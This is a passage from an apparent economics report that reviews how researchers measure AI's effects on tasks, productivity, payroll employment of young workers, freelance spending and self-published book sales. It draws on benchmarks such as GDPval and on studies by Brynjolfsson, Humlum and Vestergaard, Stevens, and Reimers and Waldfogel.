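Conversation counts have a similar weakness within one profession. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes an Anthropic study of 207,049 sessions, released in November. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of the sessions, but Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on it. Surveyed scientists ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data above data analysis in importance to their results.

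### Estimates from other sources

*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) is the closest independent check on Anthropic's coverage. It uses roughly 790,000 public, work-related conversations in English from people who had received free access to ChatGPT, each matched to as many as three O*NET tasks. It found AI use for at least three quarters of the tasks in only 0.4% of occupations, compared with 4% in Anthropic's first edition. It also gives the most weight to the arts, while Anthropic's index gives the most to computing.

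Neither number is the true one. Many of the free chats are with models as old as GPT-3.5, and Somerstep and colleagues had to adjust the threshold for covering a task because they had fewer conversations. The tenfold gap mainly shows how sensitive the statistic is. An occupation with twenty tasks needs fifteen of them to pass, and a slightly higher threshold can exclude several rare tasks at once.

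Software matches chats to tasks by comparing their text, which is also noisy. Somerstep and colleagues tested how well this method reproduces O*NET's grouping of related tasks. The correlation was 0.25 for their model and 0.20 for the one they report Anthropic used. When Garg and colleagues compared their exposure scores with Claude use across 95 countries, the association was about 0.02 for individual tasks but about 0.2 for general categories of work activity. Task data support statements about broad kinds of work much better than statements about individual tasks.

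Surveys avoid the matching problem by asking workers. About 9,700 Claude users answered a survey that Anthropic linked to their usage, and they put the share of their work that AI could do higher than observed exposure would suggest. Part of the difference arises because they were estimating what AI could do on its own rather than what they used it for. The sample also contributes, since about 30% of respondents worked in computing and Anthropic left out infrequent users. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share about 10 percentage points lower than first-year workers did. Surveys can also understate the share because people tend to under-report their use of AI, as Somerstep and colleagues point out.

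Garg and colleagues had a language model score every task separately for each of 124 economies, because software may be able to take over a task in Germany but not in a country where firms have no digital records. The share of exposed tasks ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. These shares include tasks exposed to robots and simple rule-based software as well as AI. AI plays a material part in about 35% of exposed tasks in the poorest countries and more than 70% in the richest. Applying scores made for the United States to low-income countries would wrongly mark 43% of tasks as exposed. In a test against Eurostat data, adding the country-specific scores for AI improved predictions of how many firms report using AI in 19 of 23 countries.

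Most of these measures count tasks, but the Iceberg Index, which MIT researchers released in 2025, counts wages. It compares the skills that AI tools have with the skills each US occupation requires, and weights the overlap by pay. The overlap came to 11.7% of US wages, about $1.2 trillion a year. In technology jobs, where adoption was most visible, it came to 2.2% of US wages. The index corresponds to a pay-weighted theoretical share, so it measures the pay for work that AI could do, whether or not any employer has bought the tools.

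### Benchmarks with prices attached

Usage records rarely show whether AI's work was good enough for someone to pay for it. Some benchmarks test this directly by giving models real jobs and attaching a price to each one.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, contains 1,320 tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created from their own work. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average and span 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts compare a model's work with a human's without being told which is which. A task's price is the average time experts need for it multiplied by the occupation's median hourly wage. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

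Two other benchmarks use prices from freelance work. SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI researchers released in 2025, has almost 1,500 software jobs for which clients had paid a total of $1 million, and a model's score is the money it would have earned. The best model at the time would have earned about $400,000. The Remote Labor Index, from the same year, uses whole freelance projects, which take a person much longer, and the best agents could complete fewer than 3% of them to a standard a client would accept. These scores are for 2025 models. GDPval's higher pass rate applies to the part of a job that is easiest to hand over, because the benchmark supplies all the context in the prompt and leaves out work that depends on proprietary software, tacit knowledge or communication with other people.

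A plain pass rate divides the number of tasks passed by the number attempted. A dollar-weighted rate divides the value of the tasks passed by the total value of the tasks attempted. Suppose a benchmark has eight jobs worth $100 each and two worth $4,600 each. A model that completes the eight small jobs and fails the two large ones has a plain pass rate of 80% and a dollar-weighted rate of 8%. Comparing the two rates shows whether AI is succeeding at the cheap work or the expensive work.

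Occupations rank differently when AI's work is measured by value rather than by how often it succeeds. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on GDPval's 220 public tasks and credited it with a task's full price for a win or tie and nothing for a loss. The model won or tied most often in personal care and service work, such as planning travel itineraries, but produced the most value per task in architecture and engineering, where each success replaced more expensive hours. Another AI model judged the results and agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, so small differences between occupations mean little.

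The same experiment shows that the price of replaced work can far exceed what AI earns. On average, GLM 5.2 produced work worth $74.19 per task at experts' wages and cost about $1.92 to run. A firm that ran the model itself would pay under 3% of the old price, plus the cost of having someone check the work.

Zeinali and colleagues also compared GLM 5.2 with experts who used AI. These experts took about 23% less time than those working alone, and GLM 5.2 matched their work about half as often as it matched the unaided experts' work. Measured against them, the value GLM 5.2 produced per unit of energy, net of running costs, was 70% lower. For measuring displacement, the expert who uses AI is usually the better comparison, because employers now choose between an AI system alone and a worker who uses one.

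Current scores are harder to read as a share of human work. OpenAI didn't include a GDPval score in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866 points, Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856, which is a tie given margins of about 26 points. These are Elo ratings, a system from chess that converts wins and losses between players into points. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets the scale by fixing one AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. If the points work as they do in chess, Opus 5.5 would beat that model in about 82% of comparisons. That percentage doesn't measure how often it would beat a person, so it can't serve as p in a task share.

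Models look less capable against a human standard than in the rankings. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including those two, real work tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

Researchers disagree about which jobs a priced benchmark should include. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that it is a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP or from O*NET, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields that can profit most from the strongest models. Their benchmark covers areas such as chip design, cybersecurity, law and quantitative trading, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% on November 2, 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra took the lead later that month (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases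 on GDPx*). This choice of fields suits a forecast of what AI vendors will earn but not a measure of displacement, since insurance clerks' pay is at risk even if replacing them would bring vendors little money.

### From task shares to productivity

Economists also use task shares to estimate AI's effect on the whole economy. The usual tool is Hulten's theorem, after the economist Charles Hulten, which in this setting gives a simple rule:

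productivity gain ≈ share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

If tasks that account for 5% of GDP become 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with about 1% fewer resources. The share of GDP is the correct weight, rather than the number of tasks, because it measures how much the economy spends on them.

Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). About 20% of US tasks were exposed to AI, and he assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, which gives tasks worth 4.6% of GDP. Multiplying that share by an average cost saving of 14.4% gives a 0.66% gain in total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined) over the whole decade. Acemoglu lowered this to about 0.53% to allow for tasks that would be harder for AI to learn.

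That estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because its cost savings came from experiments with the first chat assistants, which cut labor costs by an average of 27%. Appel and colleagues later applied the same theorem to Claude's estimates of how much faster people finish tasks with its help. Claude estimated that requests that take a high-school education to understand went nine times faster and those that take a college degree twelve times faster, a time saving of about 90%. Appel and colleagues calculated that this would raise labor productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year for a decade. The two estimates don't measure quite the same thing, because labor productivity also includes the effect of extra investment, but this explains only part of the large gap between them.

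Appel and colleagues then varied their assumptions:

| Assumption | Added labor productivity growth, points a year |
|---|---|
| Claude's speedups at face value | 1.8 |
| Speedups discounted by success rate | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Tasks within a job substitute poorly for one another | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Poor substitution and the success discount | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Tasks substitute easily | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| Face value, counting every task with at least 15 conversations | about 5 |

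How easily workers can substitute one task for another matters because Hulten's rule is exact only for small changes. If AI makes lesson planning ten times faster but teachers still spend the same hours in the classroom, classroom time becomes the bottleneck and further gains in planning add little. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is below 1 when tasks depend on each other and above 1 when workers can shift towards the tasks AI has sped up. The table uses 0.5 for its low case and 1.5 for its high case.

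The last row gives the most reason to doubt the headline estimate of 1.8. That estimate counts only tasks with at least 200 conversations in a million, a cutoff Appel and colleagues chose because it reproduced their earlier result. Including rarer tasks almost triples the estimate. As with the cutoffs for calling a novel AI-made, the result depends heavily on the rule for what counts as affected.

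More recent models let users set these assumptions. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* treats each job as a set of tasks that AI leaves alone, assists with, automates or creates, and projects the US economy in 2030 from the reader's guesses about how capable and widely used AI will be. Its scenarios range from business as usual to growth faster than any on record.

Productivity estimates and revenue shares can differ greatly for the same work, because Hulten's theorem weights tasks by their cost before AI made them cheaper. In the earlier example of basic wills, AI drafted 900 wills a year at $0.50 each instead of $150. If those prices reflect costs, the economy saves $134,550 a year, while the sellers of AI wills take in $450.

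## Measuring what AI does to jobs, pay and freelance earnings

A high task share doesn't show whether anyone has lost money. To find out, a researcher has to follow the wage bill, the total that employers pay for labor:

wage bill = headcount × hours per worker × pay per hour

Employers can change headcount, hours and hourly pay at the same time. If headcount falls by 5%, hours per worker fall by 4% and hourly pay rises by 2%, the wage bill falls by 7%. A layoff count would miss part of that loss, and workers would appear better off in hourly pay statistics.

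Wage bills also change for reasons unrelated to AI, so most studies use difference-in-differences. They take the change in a group that AI affects and subtract the change over the same period in a similar but less affected group. If the wage bill grows by 2% in exposed occupations and by 6% in others, the estimated effect is −4 percentage points, even though both increased. The method assumes that wage bills in the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. Much of the disagreement between studies of AI and jobs comes from the choice of comparison group.

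### Why average pay can rise while the wage bill falls

In a hypothetical team of ten, five people earn $40,000 and five earn $80,000. The lower-paid five leave over a year or two, and the firm gives their work to AI instead of hiring replacements.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 10 | 5 |
| Wage bill | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| Average pay | $60,000 | $80,000 |

Average pay rose by a third even though nobody got a raise, while the wage bill fell by a third. If the firm had also cut the pay of the remaining five workers by 10%, average pay would still be 20% higher than before.

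A researcher can avoid this composition trap by comparing the pay of the same people over time, or the starting pay of new hires in different years. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, did both with records from ADP, a US payroll company. Among people who stayed at the same firm, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI, for younger and older workers alike. Starting pay for young hires had no clear relationship with exposure. The records leave out bonuses, commissions, overtime and equity, which matter most in the highly paid exposed occupations, so employers could have cut those without the study detecting it.

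Steady pay also doesn't prove that AI had no effect. Automating the easy parts of a job can leave fewer but better-paid specialists, while automating the expert parts can open the job to lower-paid workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these two effects may be offsetting each other, or that employers are slow to change pay.

### Young workers on US payrolls

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a much larger change in headcount. The August 2026 revision of their study covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at a fixed set of firms, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by theoretical exposure to AI, using Eloundou and colleagues' scores.

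Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Because base pay barely diverged, the young workers' combined base pay probably fell short by close to 19% as well.

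The pattern across occupations suggests that AI plays some part in slower job growth for young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data to separate occupations where people mostly have Claude do a task (automation) from those where Claude mostly assists. Employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in the automation measure. Assistance showed no such relationship for this age group and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40.

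Layoff counts would not show this loss, because it came from reduced hiring. In the payroll data, young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and that drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. Suppose a firm has 100 junior staff, a fifth of whom leave each year, and it cuts its annual hiring from 20 to 10. After two years it has 82 juniors and has laid off no one. The people who lost income are the applicants it didn't hire, so a survey of its staff would miss them too.

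Job postings are an unreliable way to count the missing hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs they have less intention of filling. Hiring rates by age and occupation from payroll records are a better measure. Layoffs may still matter in some places, since researchers in California found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

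### Other causes that can look like AI

US interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting back. Young people suffer most from any hiring slowdown because more of them are looking for a first job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing young workers' employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms with records since 2018:

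| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, most versus least exposed fifth |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points |
| Interest rates, remote work and college share together | −8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. But sensitivity was measured using rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that produce goods, so it may understate the effect of the 2022 increases on office work. Removing technology firms or computing occupations also makes little difference to the gap.

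Education is the most serious rival explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and the last figure in the table is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Whether to adjust depends on why graduates' jobs suffered. If the pandemic damaged graduates' skills or the market for them, the smaller figure is the better estimate. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge taught in college, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect, and the larger figure is better. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, so the estimate should be a range of about 8 to 18 points.

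The starting date also affects the estimate. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, peaked around mid-2020 and had returned to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022. This relative employment is now about 30 points below its peak. A researcher who measured from mid-2020 would attribute all 30 points to AI, although 13 of them only reversed the pandemic rise. A reversal alone would have ended at the old level, but the decline has continued for more than three years since.

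The size of the gap also depends on the sample. The payroll data overrepresent ADP's larger clients and more exposed occupations. The equivalent gap for 2022 to 2024 was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, an annual Census Bureau household survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ most in education, health care and public administration, where the Census survey shows young workers' employment growing faster in exposed jobs than in other jobs. The 19% shortfall is therefore better evidence about office work at established firms than about all young Americans.

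### Comparing firms and workers that adopted AI

Exposure scores describe occupations, so they can't distinguish an employer that uses AI from one that doesn't. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces to official records of their earnings and hours. The survey covered 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, customer support specialists, office clerks and teachers.

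Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than comparable workers who had neither used a chatbot nor been encouraged to. That gap existed before ChatGPT, so comparing pay at a single point in time would mislead. Measured as a change since November 2022, the average effect on earnings was close to zero, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. Daily users and people who reported saving more than an hour a day had no detectable gain or loss either. Total hours and wage bills followed the same path at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use as they did elsewhere.

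The work people did changed. About 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and about 17% of users at workplaces with chatbot initiatives had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who switched than for other employed Danes, but too few switched to raise the average.

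Early-career employment fell in several exposed Danish occupations, including software development and customer support, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged AI use than at others. The early-career share of jobs in the 11 occupations, about 8%, dropped by about 0.6 percentage points. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that AI adoption could account for at most 0.14 points of that drop.

Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison of adopters and non-adopters can miss effects that reach both groups. If a software firm stops hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work next year, applicants lose income even though the firm has not adopted AI. An effect across a whole occupation would also cancel out. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such spillovers are small, since the 11 occupations they studied kept a stable 20% share of all Danish hours and earnings, and 99.5% of non-users said that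 chatbots had not affected their pay. But their records end in December 2024, before AI agents were widely used at work.

The more recent *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) combined two sources of data on 21,559 US firms: payment records from Ramp, which processes businesses' card spending and bills, and employment histories that Revelio Labs compiles from online professional profiles. Over the two years after adopting AI, the third of adopters that spent the most on it per employee had about 10% higher headcount than similar firms that had not yet adopted it. Their entry-level headcount rose by 12%. Adopters that spent less had no significant change in headcount.

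The heavy spenders had 27 employees on average, spent about $34 per employee a month on AI, and were already growing at a median of 8.9% a year, compared with 1.6% for firms that never adopted. Kharazian and colleagues compared them with later adopters to get a closer match, but headcount trends still differed in 3 of the 11 months they checked before adoption, so some of the 10% may reflect growth that would have happened without AI. A firm can also use AI to win customers from a rival that then cuts staff, and the estimate would not subtract those lost jobs from the adopter's gains. Entry-level staff made up a growing share of the heavy spenders' employees and managers a shrinking one, so these firms' wage bills probably rose by less than their headcount.

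### Industry totals and executives' estimates

Makridis and Johnston, writing in the online magazine ProMarket, compare industries rather than firms, using records that cover over 95% of US employers from 2017 to 2024. By 2024, an industry one standard deviation more exposed to AI had about 10% more output, 3.9% more employment and 4.8% higher total wages. Where AI could do tasks without human help, employment didn't change significantly and total wages fell slightly.

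These results show workers as a group earning more money but receiving a smaller share of output. Wages account for about 60% of output, so a 4.8% rise in the wage bill equals 2.9% of the original output, or about 29 cents of each added dollar. Labor's share would fall from 60% to about 57%. A study could therefore report either a gain or a loss for workers, depending on whether it tracked the wage bill or only labor's share. Makridis and Johnston date the start of these effects to 2021 and attribute them to early business tools such as GitHub Copilot. But the economy was also recovering from the pandemic that year, which may have helped some industries more than others.

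A further method is to ask the people who decide on hiring. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 senior financial executives, mostly in US firms, between November 2025 and January 2026. The executives estimated how much AI had changed output per worker and, separately, how much it had changed revenue and headcount. Subtracting the headcount change from the revenue change gives a second, implied estimate of productivity growth:

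| Year | Productivity gain executives reported | Gain implied by revenue and headcount |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 2026 (expected) | 3.0% | 1.8% |

Baslandze and colleagues think revenue lags behind the improvement, because the gain reported for 2025 matches the one implied for 2026. This is weak evidence, since the match depends on a forecast by the same executives. Executives may also overrate tools they chose to buy, or AI may improve the product without customers paying more for it.

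For displacement, the headcount answers matter more than either productivity figure. In answers weighted to match the US economy, the executives reported that AI had about zero effect on employment in 2025 and expected it to reduce employment by 0.4% in 2026, or about 502,000 jobs (95% interval 78,000 to 925,000). Larger companies expected cuts, while smaller ones expected slight growth. The executives also expected routine clerical workers' share of staff to fall by about 2.2 percentage points by 2028, so some workers could lose pay even if total employment doesn't fall.

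### How the findings can all hold

The losses on US payrolls are concentrated in a small group. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations in November 2022. Young workers in those occupations are therefore at most 6% of the sample. A shortfall of a fifth among them is about 1% of total headcount, and a smaller share of total pay because young workers earn less than average. Steady total employment and executives seeing almost no overall effect are consistent with a serious loss for young people in exposed jobs.

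The Danish results are harder to reconcile by size, because Humlum and Vestergaard looked at early-career jobs directly. The difference lies partly in timing, with 18 more months of data in the US study, and partly in the comparison that each study makes:

| Study | What it compares | Losses it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | More and less exposed occupations, by age | Changes at firms outside the payroll sample |
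| Humlum and Vestergaard | AI adopters and non-adopters in the same occupation | Losses that affect a whole occupation, including hiring freezes in anticipation of AI |
| Kharazian and colleagues | Earlier and later adopters | Jobs that adopters' competitors cut |
| Makridis and Johnston | More and less exposed industries | Losses in one occupation that gains in another offset |
| Baslandze and colleagues | Nothing, since executives estimate the effect themselves | Jobs at firms that closed or that competitors cut |

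Makridis and Johnston add that collective bargaining, which covers about 82% of Danish workers, could keep pay from responding to AI. This can't be the whole explanation, because Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect among software developers and marketing professionals, who negotiate pay individually.

The main unresolved question is whether young workers' jobs are disappearing at the firms that use AI. The Danish evidence and the evidence on heavy AI spenders both suggest they aren't, but we can't test this with ADP's US payroll records because they don't identify the firms. Comparing states is a rough substitute. Employment among the most exposed young workers fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and the drop was smallest in the states with the lowest use. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* still tracks the payroll figures, so forecasters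 can check whether the gap keeps widening.

### Freelance markets, where each job has a price

On a marketplace such as Upwork or Fiverr, each job has a price, and a client can stop buying without laying anyone off. AI's effects should therefore appear there sooner than on payrolls. The equivalent of the wage bill is simple:

freelance earnings = jobs posted × share filled × price per job

Many studies count only job postings. Demirci and co-authors, in a 2025 paper in *Management Science*, found large falls in postings for writing, coding and image work, the kinds of work that generative AI can automate. But a fall in postings can overstate the money lost if the lowest-paid jobs disappear first. Suppose a marketplace has 80 jobs at $50 and 20 at $1,000. If 60 of the small jobs disappear and clients fill all the rest, postings fall by 60% but earnings fall by only 12.5%, from $24,000 to $21,000.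 The average price more than doubles only because the mix of jobs has changed, which is the composition trap.

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses records from Ramp, where Stevens works, of what firms spent each quarter on freelance marketplaces and AI vendors from late 2021 to late 2025. The study ranks firms by the share of their spending that went to marketplaces before ChatGPT, then compares how the most dependent 25% and the least dependent 25% changed afterwards. The most dependent firms adopted AI earlier, and the share of their spending that went to AI vendors rose by 0.8 percentage points more than it did for the least dependent firms. They also cut freelance spending.

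Stevens estimates that among these firms, each dollar that freelancers lost went with about $0.03 of extra AI spending. For the next most dependent group the figure was $0.30, and Stevens thinks the truth probably lies between the two. A simpler check gives a figure near the low end. The 0.8-point rise in AI's share accompanied a fall of about 15 points in the marketplaces' share, which implies about $0.05 per dollar if total spending stayed the same. The choice matters a great deal to anyone who wants to infer lost earnings from AI vendors' revenue:

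| AI spending per freelance dollar lost | Freelance earnings lost per $1 million of AI spending that replaces freelancers |
|---|---|
| $0.03 | $33 million |
| $0.05 | $20 million |
| $0.30 | $3.3 million |

The calculation applies only to AI spending that replaces freelancers, which is a small part of the total. *What the jobs report won't show* (Moretti, 2026) published Stevens's update to the first quarter of 2026. Marketplaces' share of the firms' spending had fallen from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.10%, while AI vendors' share had risen from zero to 5.98%. Dividing the rise by the fall would give more than $10 of AI spending for every freelance dollar lost, over 300 times Stevens's main estimate. Most of the new AI spending clearly pays for things that freelancers never did, so the replacement ratio has to be estimated by comparing firms that relied on freelancers to different degrees.

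Moretti also reports that 58.5% of the businesses that used freelancers in 2022 had stopped by early 2026, up eight points since the second quarter of 2025. That figure has no comparison group, and some clients finish a project and never return, with or without AI. It also leaves out businesses that started using freelancers after 2022. The fall in marketplaces' share of spending starts a year before ChatGPT's release, so it includes any decline that was already under way.

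A drop in freelance spending can also overstate the loss to workers as a whole, because firms may move some of the work to employees. A firm might cut $100,000 of freelance spending, spend $3,000 more on AI and hire an employee for $60,000 to do the work with it. Freelancers lose $100,000, but total labor income falls by only $40,000. Kharazian and colleagues found that heavy AI spenders on the same payment platform added administrative and customer service staff, so some firms may be making this shift. Their study covers employees and Stevens's covers freelancers, and neither calculates the net change in the same firms' total labor spending.

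## Weighting books, music and web articles by sales and attention

When a client stops hiring a freelancer, researchers can count the lost job. Novelists and musicians usually lose income more gradually, as buyers spread their money and time over more products. To measure that loss, researchers have to add up what AI-made and human-made products each earned, or how much attention each got. Two research teams have done this for books, one with sales records and the other with reader ratings.

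### Novels weighted by copies and revenue

Chakrabarty and colleagues matched their 14,419 self-published novels to daily sales and prices from a major publisher's panel. They counted each novel's sales from its pre-orders to 90 days after release, so books from 2023 did not have more time to sell than books from 2026. Novels with substantial AI text made up 20% of the titles, 12.1% of the copies sold and 11.3% of the revenue.

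The average novel with substantial AI text therefore sold about 55% as many copies as the average other novel, at a price about 7% lower. Multiplying 0.55 by 0.93 gives the relative value per unit of 0.51 calculated earlier. Nearly all of the gap in value comes from selling fewer copies.

That 0.51 treats every novel above the 25% cutoff alike. The study also gives revenue shares at other cutoffs, and subtracting each from the next shows how earnings vary with the amount of AI text:

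| Share of the text flagged as AI | Share of titles | Share of revenue | Revenue per title (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 72.5% | 1.15 |
| Up to 10% | 12.2% | 12.3% | 1.01 |
| 10% to 25% | 4.9% | 3.9% | 0.80 |
| 25% to 50% | 5.0% | 4.2% | 0.84 |
| More than 50% | 15.0% | 7.1% | 0.47 |

Novels with 25% to 50% of their text flagged as AI-generated earned about as much as those with 10% to 25%, but earnings dropped sharply above 50%. Books above 50% account for 7.9 of the 8.7 percentage points by which AI's share of revenue falls short of its share of titles. This doesn't prove that more AI text lowers sales, because people who use a model to write most of a book may also have less experience or spend less on marketing.

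Averages also hide wide variation in sales between books. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite press reports of an author known as Coral Hart, who released more than 200 romance novels in a year and sold roughly 50,000 copies, or about 250 of each. In their sample, the top-earning novel with substantial AI text sold 80,431 copies and took in $643,000 in its first year. A count of titles would give Hart's novels more than 200 times the weight of that one book, even though it sold more copies than all of hers combined.

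### Why a pooled share understates the present

The 12.1% combines launches from January 2023 to March 2026, including months when AI had written almost none of the books. Measured by quarter, novels with substantial AI text grew from almost no sales in early 2023 to about 20% of copies sold by the second quarter of 2026. Novels with light AI text accounted for about another 19%.

Pooling can distort the relative value per unit as well as the share. In this hypothetical market, an AI-made book earns 60% as much as a human-made one in both years, but AI's share of titles grows and every book earns less in the second year:

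| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made books | 95 earning $1,000 | 60 earning $700 | 155 earning $884 on average |
| AI-made books | 5 earning $600 | 40 earning $420 | 45 earning $440 on average |
| AI's share of titles | 5% | 40% | 22.5% |
| AI's share of revenue | 3.1% | 28.6% | 12.6% |
| Relative value per unit | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The pooled ratio is too low because most of the AI-made books came out in the bad year. Something similar probably happened in the real data on novels. Revenue per book rose in 2024 but was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases, and books with no AI text lost some of their lead. The 0.51 ratio therefore probably understates what a novel with substantial AI text earns compared with others released at the same time. For a forecast, the latest complete quarter is a better starting point than the three-year total.

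The sample behind the quarterly share contains only novels released since January 2023. Readers still buy older ones, so AI's share of all self-published fiction that people bought in mid-2026 would be below 20%.

AI-made novels also reached the sample's best sellers. Chakrabarty and colleagues selected the top 25 sampled titles in each genre by Amazon sales rank. Among titles that newly entered this group, the share with substantial AI text rose from near zero to 31%. Because the group was drawn only from the sample, many of these books would rank much lower on Amazon's own lists.

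### Using reader ratings when sales are secret

Reimers and Waldfogel cover all 30 of Amazon's ebook categories, from romance to medical books. They have no sales figures for recent years, so they use the number of reader ratings instead. In older data with both measures, the correlation between the logarithms of ratings and sales was nearly 0.4 a month after release and 0.6 after about seven months. Ratings are therefore a usable guide to the sales of large groups of books but a poor one for a single title.

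Of 48,193 books tested for AI text, 14,401 (30%) contained some. Those books averaged 5.96 ratings each, compared with 82.53 for the human-written books. They therefore received about 86,000 of the 2.87 million total ratings, or 3%. Measured by ratings, their value per unit relative to human-written books would be 0.07, far below the 0.51 for novels.

The books' ages exaggerate this gap. The sample goes back to 2020, when almost no books contained AI text, so the human-written books came out 1.2 years earlier on average. A book from 2020 had more than five years to collect ratings before the April 2026 count, while one from December 2025 had about four months.

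To correct for this, Reimers and Waldfogel counted ratings in February and April 2026 and used the change to estimate how fast books gain ratings at each age. They then projected each book's ratings to six years after release. Among books released from 2023 to 2025 in the same category and month, those with AI text would get 61% fewer ratings than the others.

The 0.39 can't simply replace the 0.07, because it comes from a regression on logarithms, which compares typical books. A value share depends on averages, which a few hits dominate. If human authors write most of the hits, the ratio of the averages will be lower than 0.39 even among books of the same age. AI text appeared in 52.7% of books released in 2025, so a ratio of 0.07 would give those books 7% of the readership, and a ratio of 0.39 would give them 30%.

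Ratings also don't account for price. The AI books in the sample cost $7.94 on average and the human-written ones $16.46. If price didn't vary with popularity within either group, AI's share of the money would be about half its share of the ratings. The price gap among self-published novels was only 7%, so how much to discount AI's share depends on which books compete with each other.

The ratio is also rising. In a separate sample from eight narrow subcategories, after the same adjustment for age, books with AI text got 11% as many ratings as other books in 2023 and 22% as many in 2025. When one author had published both kinds of book, the AI ones got 65% as many ratings as the others in 2023 and 71% as many in 2025. This ratio rose much less, so most of the overall increase probably came from better-read authors starting to use AI.

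AI text appeared in over 40% of the 2023–2025 books by authors who started publishing after 2022, but in only about 10% of books by authors who had published before. If established authors adopt AI for the books they would have written anyway, AI's share of sales could rise quickly without a further surge in releases, and forecasters who track only upload counts would miss the rise.

The extra books have so far had little effect on the most popular titles. In categories where releases grew fastest, Reimers and Waldfogel found no clear change in readership of the 200 most popular new titles each month, but readership rose for titles ranked below those. This fits with the novels study, since the top 25 of a sample includes less popular titles than the top 25 of a whole category.

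Buyers gained something from the wider choice. The May 2026 version of the study estimates that AI books raised the consumer surplus from 2025's new releases by 7.2%, or between 3.2% and 9.8% depending on how readily readers swap one book for another. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) estimates a gain of roughly 5%, or 10% at the peak rate of releases, by comparing all new books before and after language models spread. In the abstract of their newest revision, Reimers and Waldfogel give no percentage and write that surplus rose "only modestly". The 7.2% is the most recent number and is best treated as provisional.

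### What "displaced" means in the two book studies

Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that AI has not displaced authors who were active before language models. Chakrabarty and colleagues measure something different and find that books with no AI text lost revenue and top ranks to AI-assisted ones.

Reimers and Waldfogel count releases by groups of writers who first published between 2010 and 2022, adjusting for how output changes over a career. These writers' releases stayed level until mid-2023 and rose above that level from 2024. In the newest revision, Reimers and Waldfogel also find that these writers' output of books without AI text held steady.

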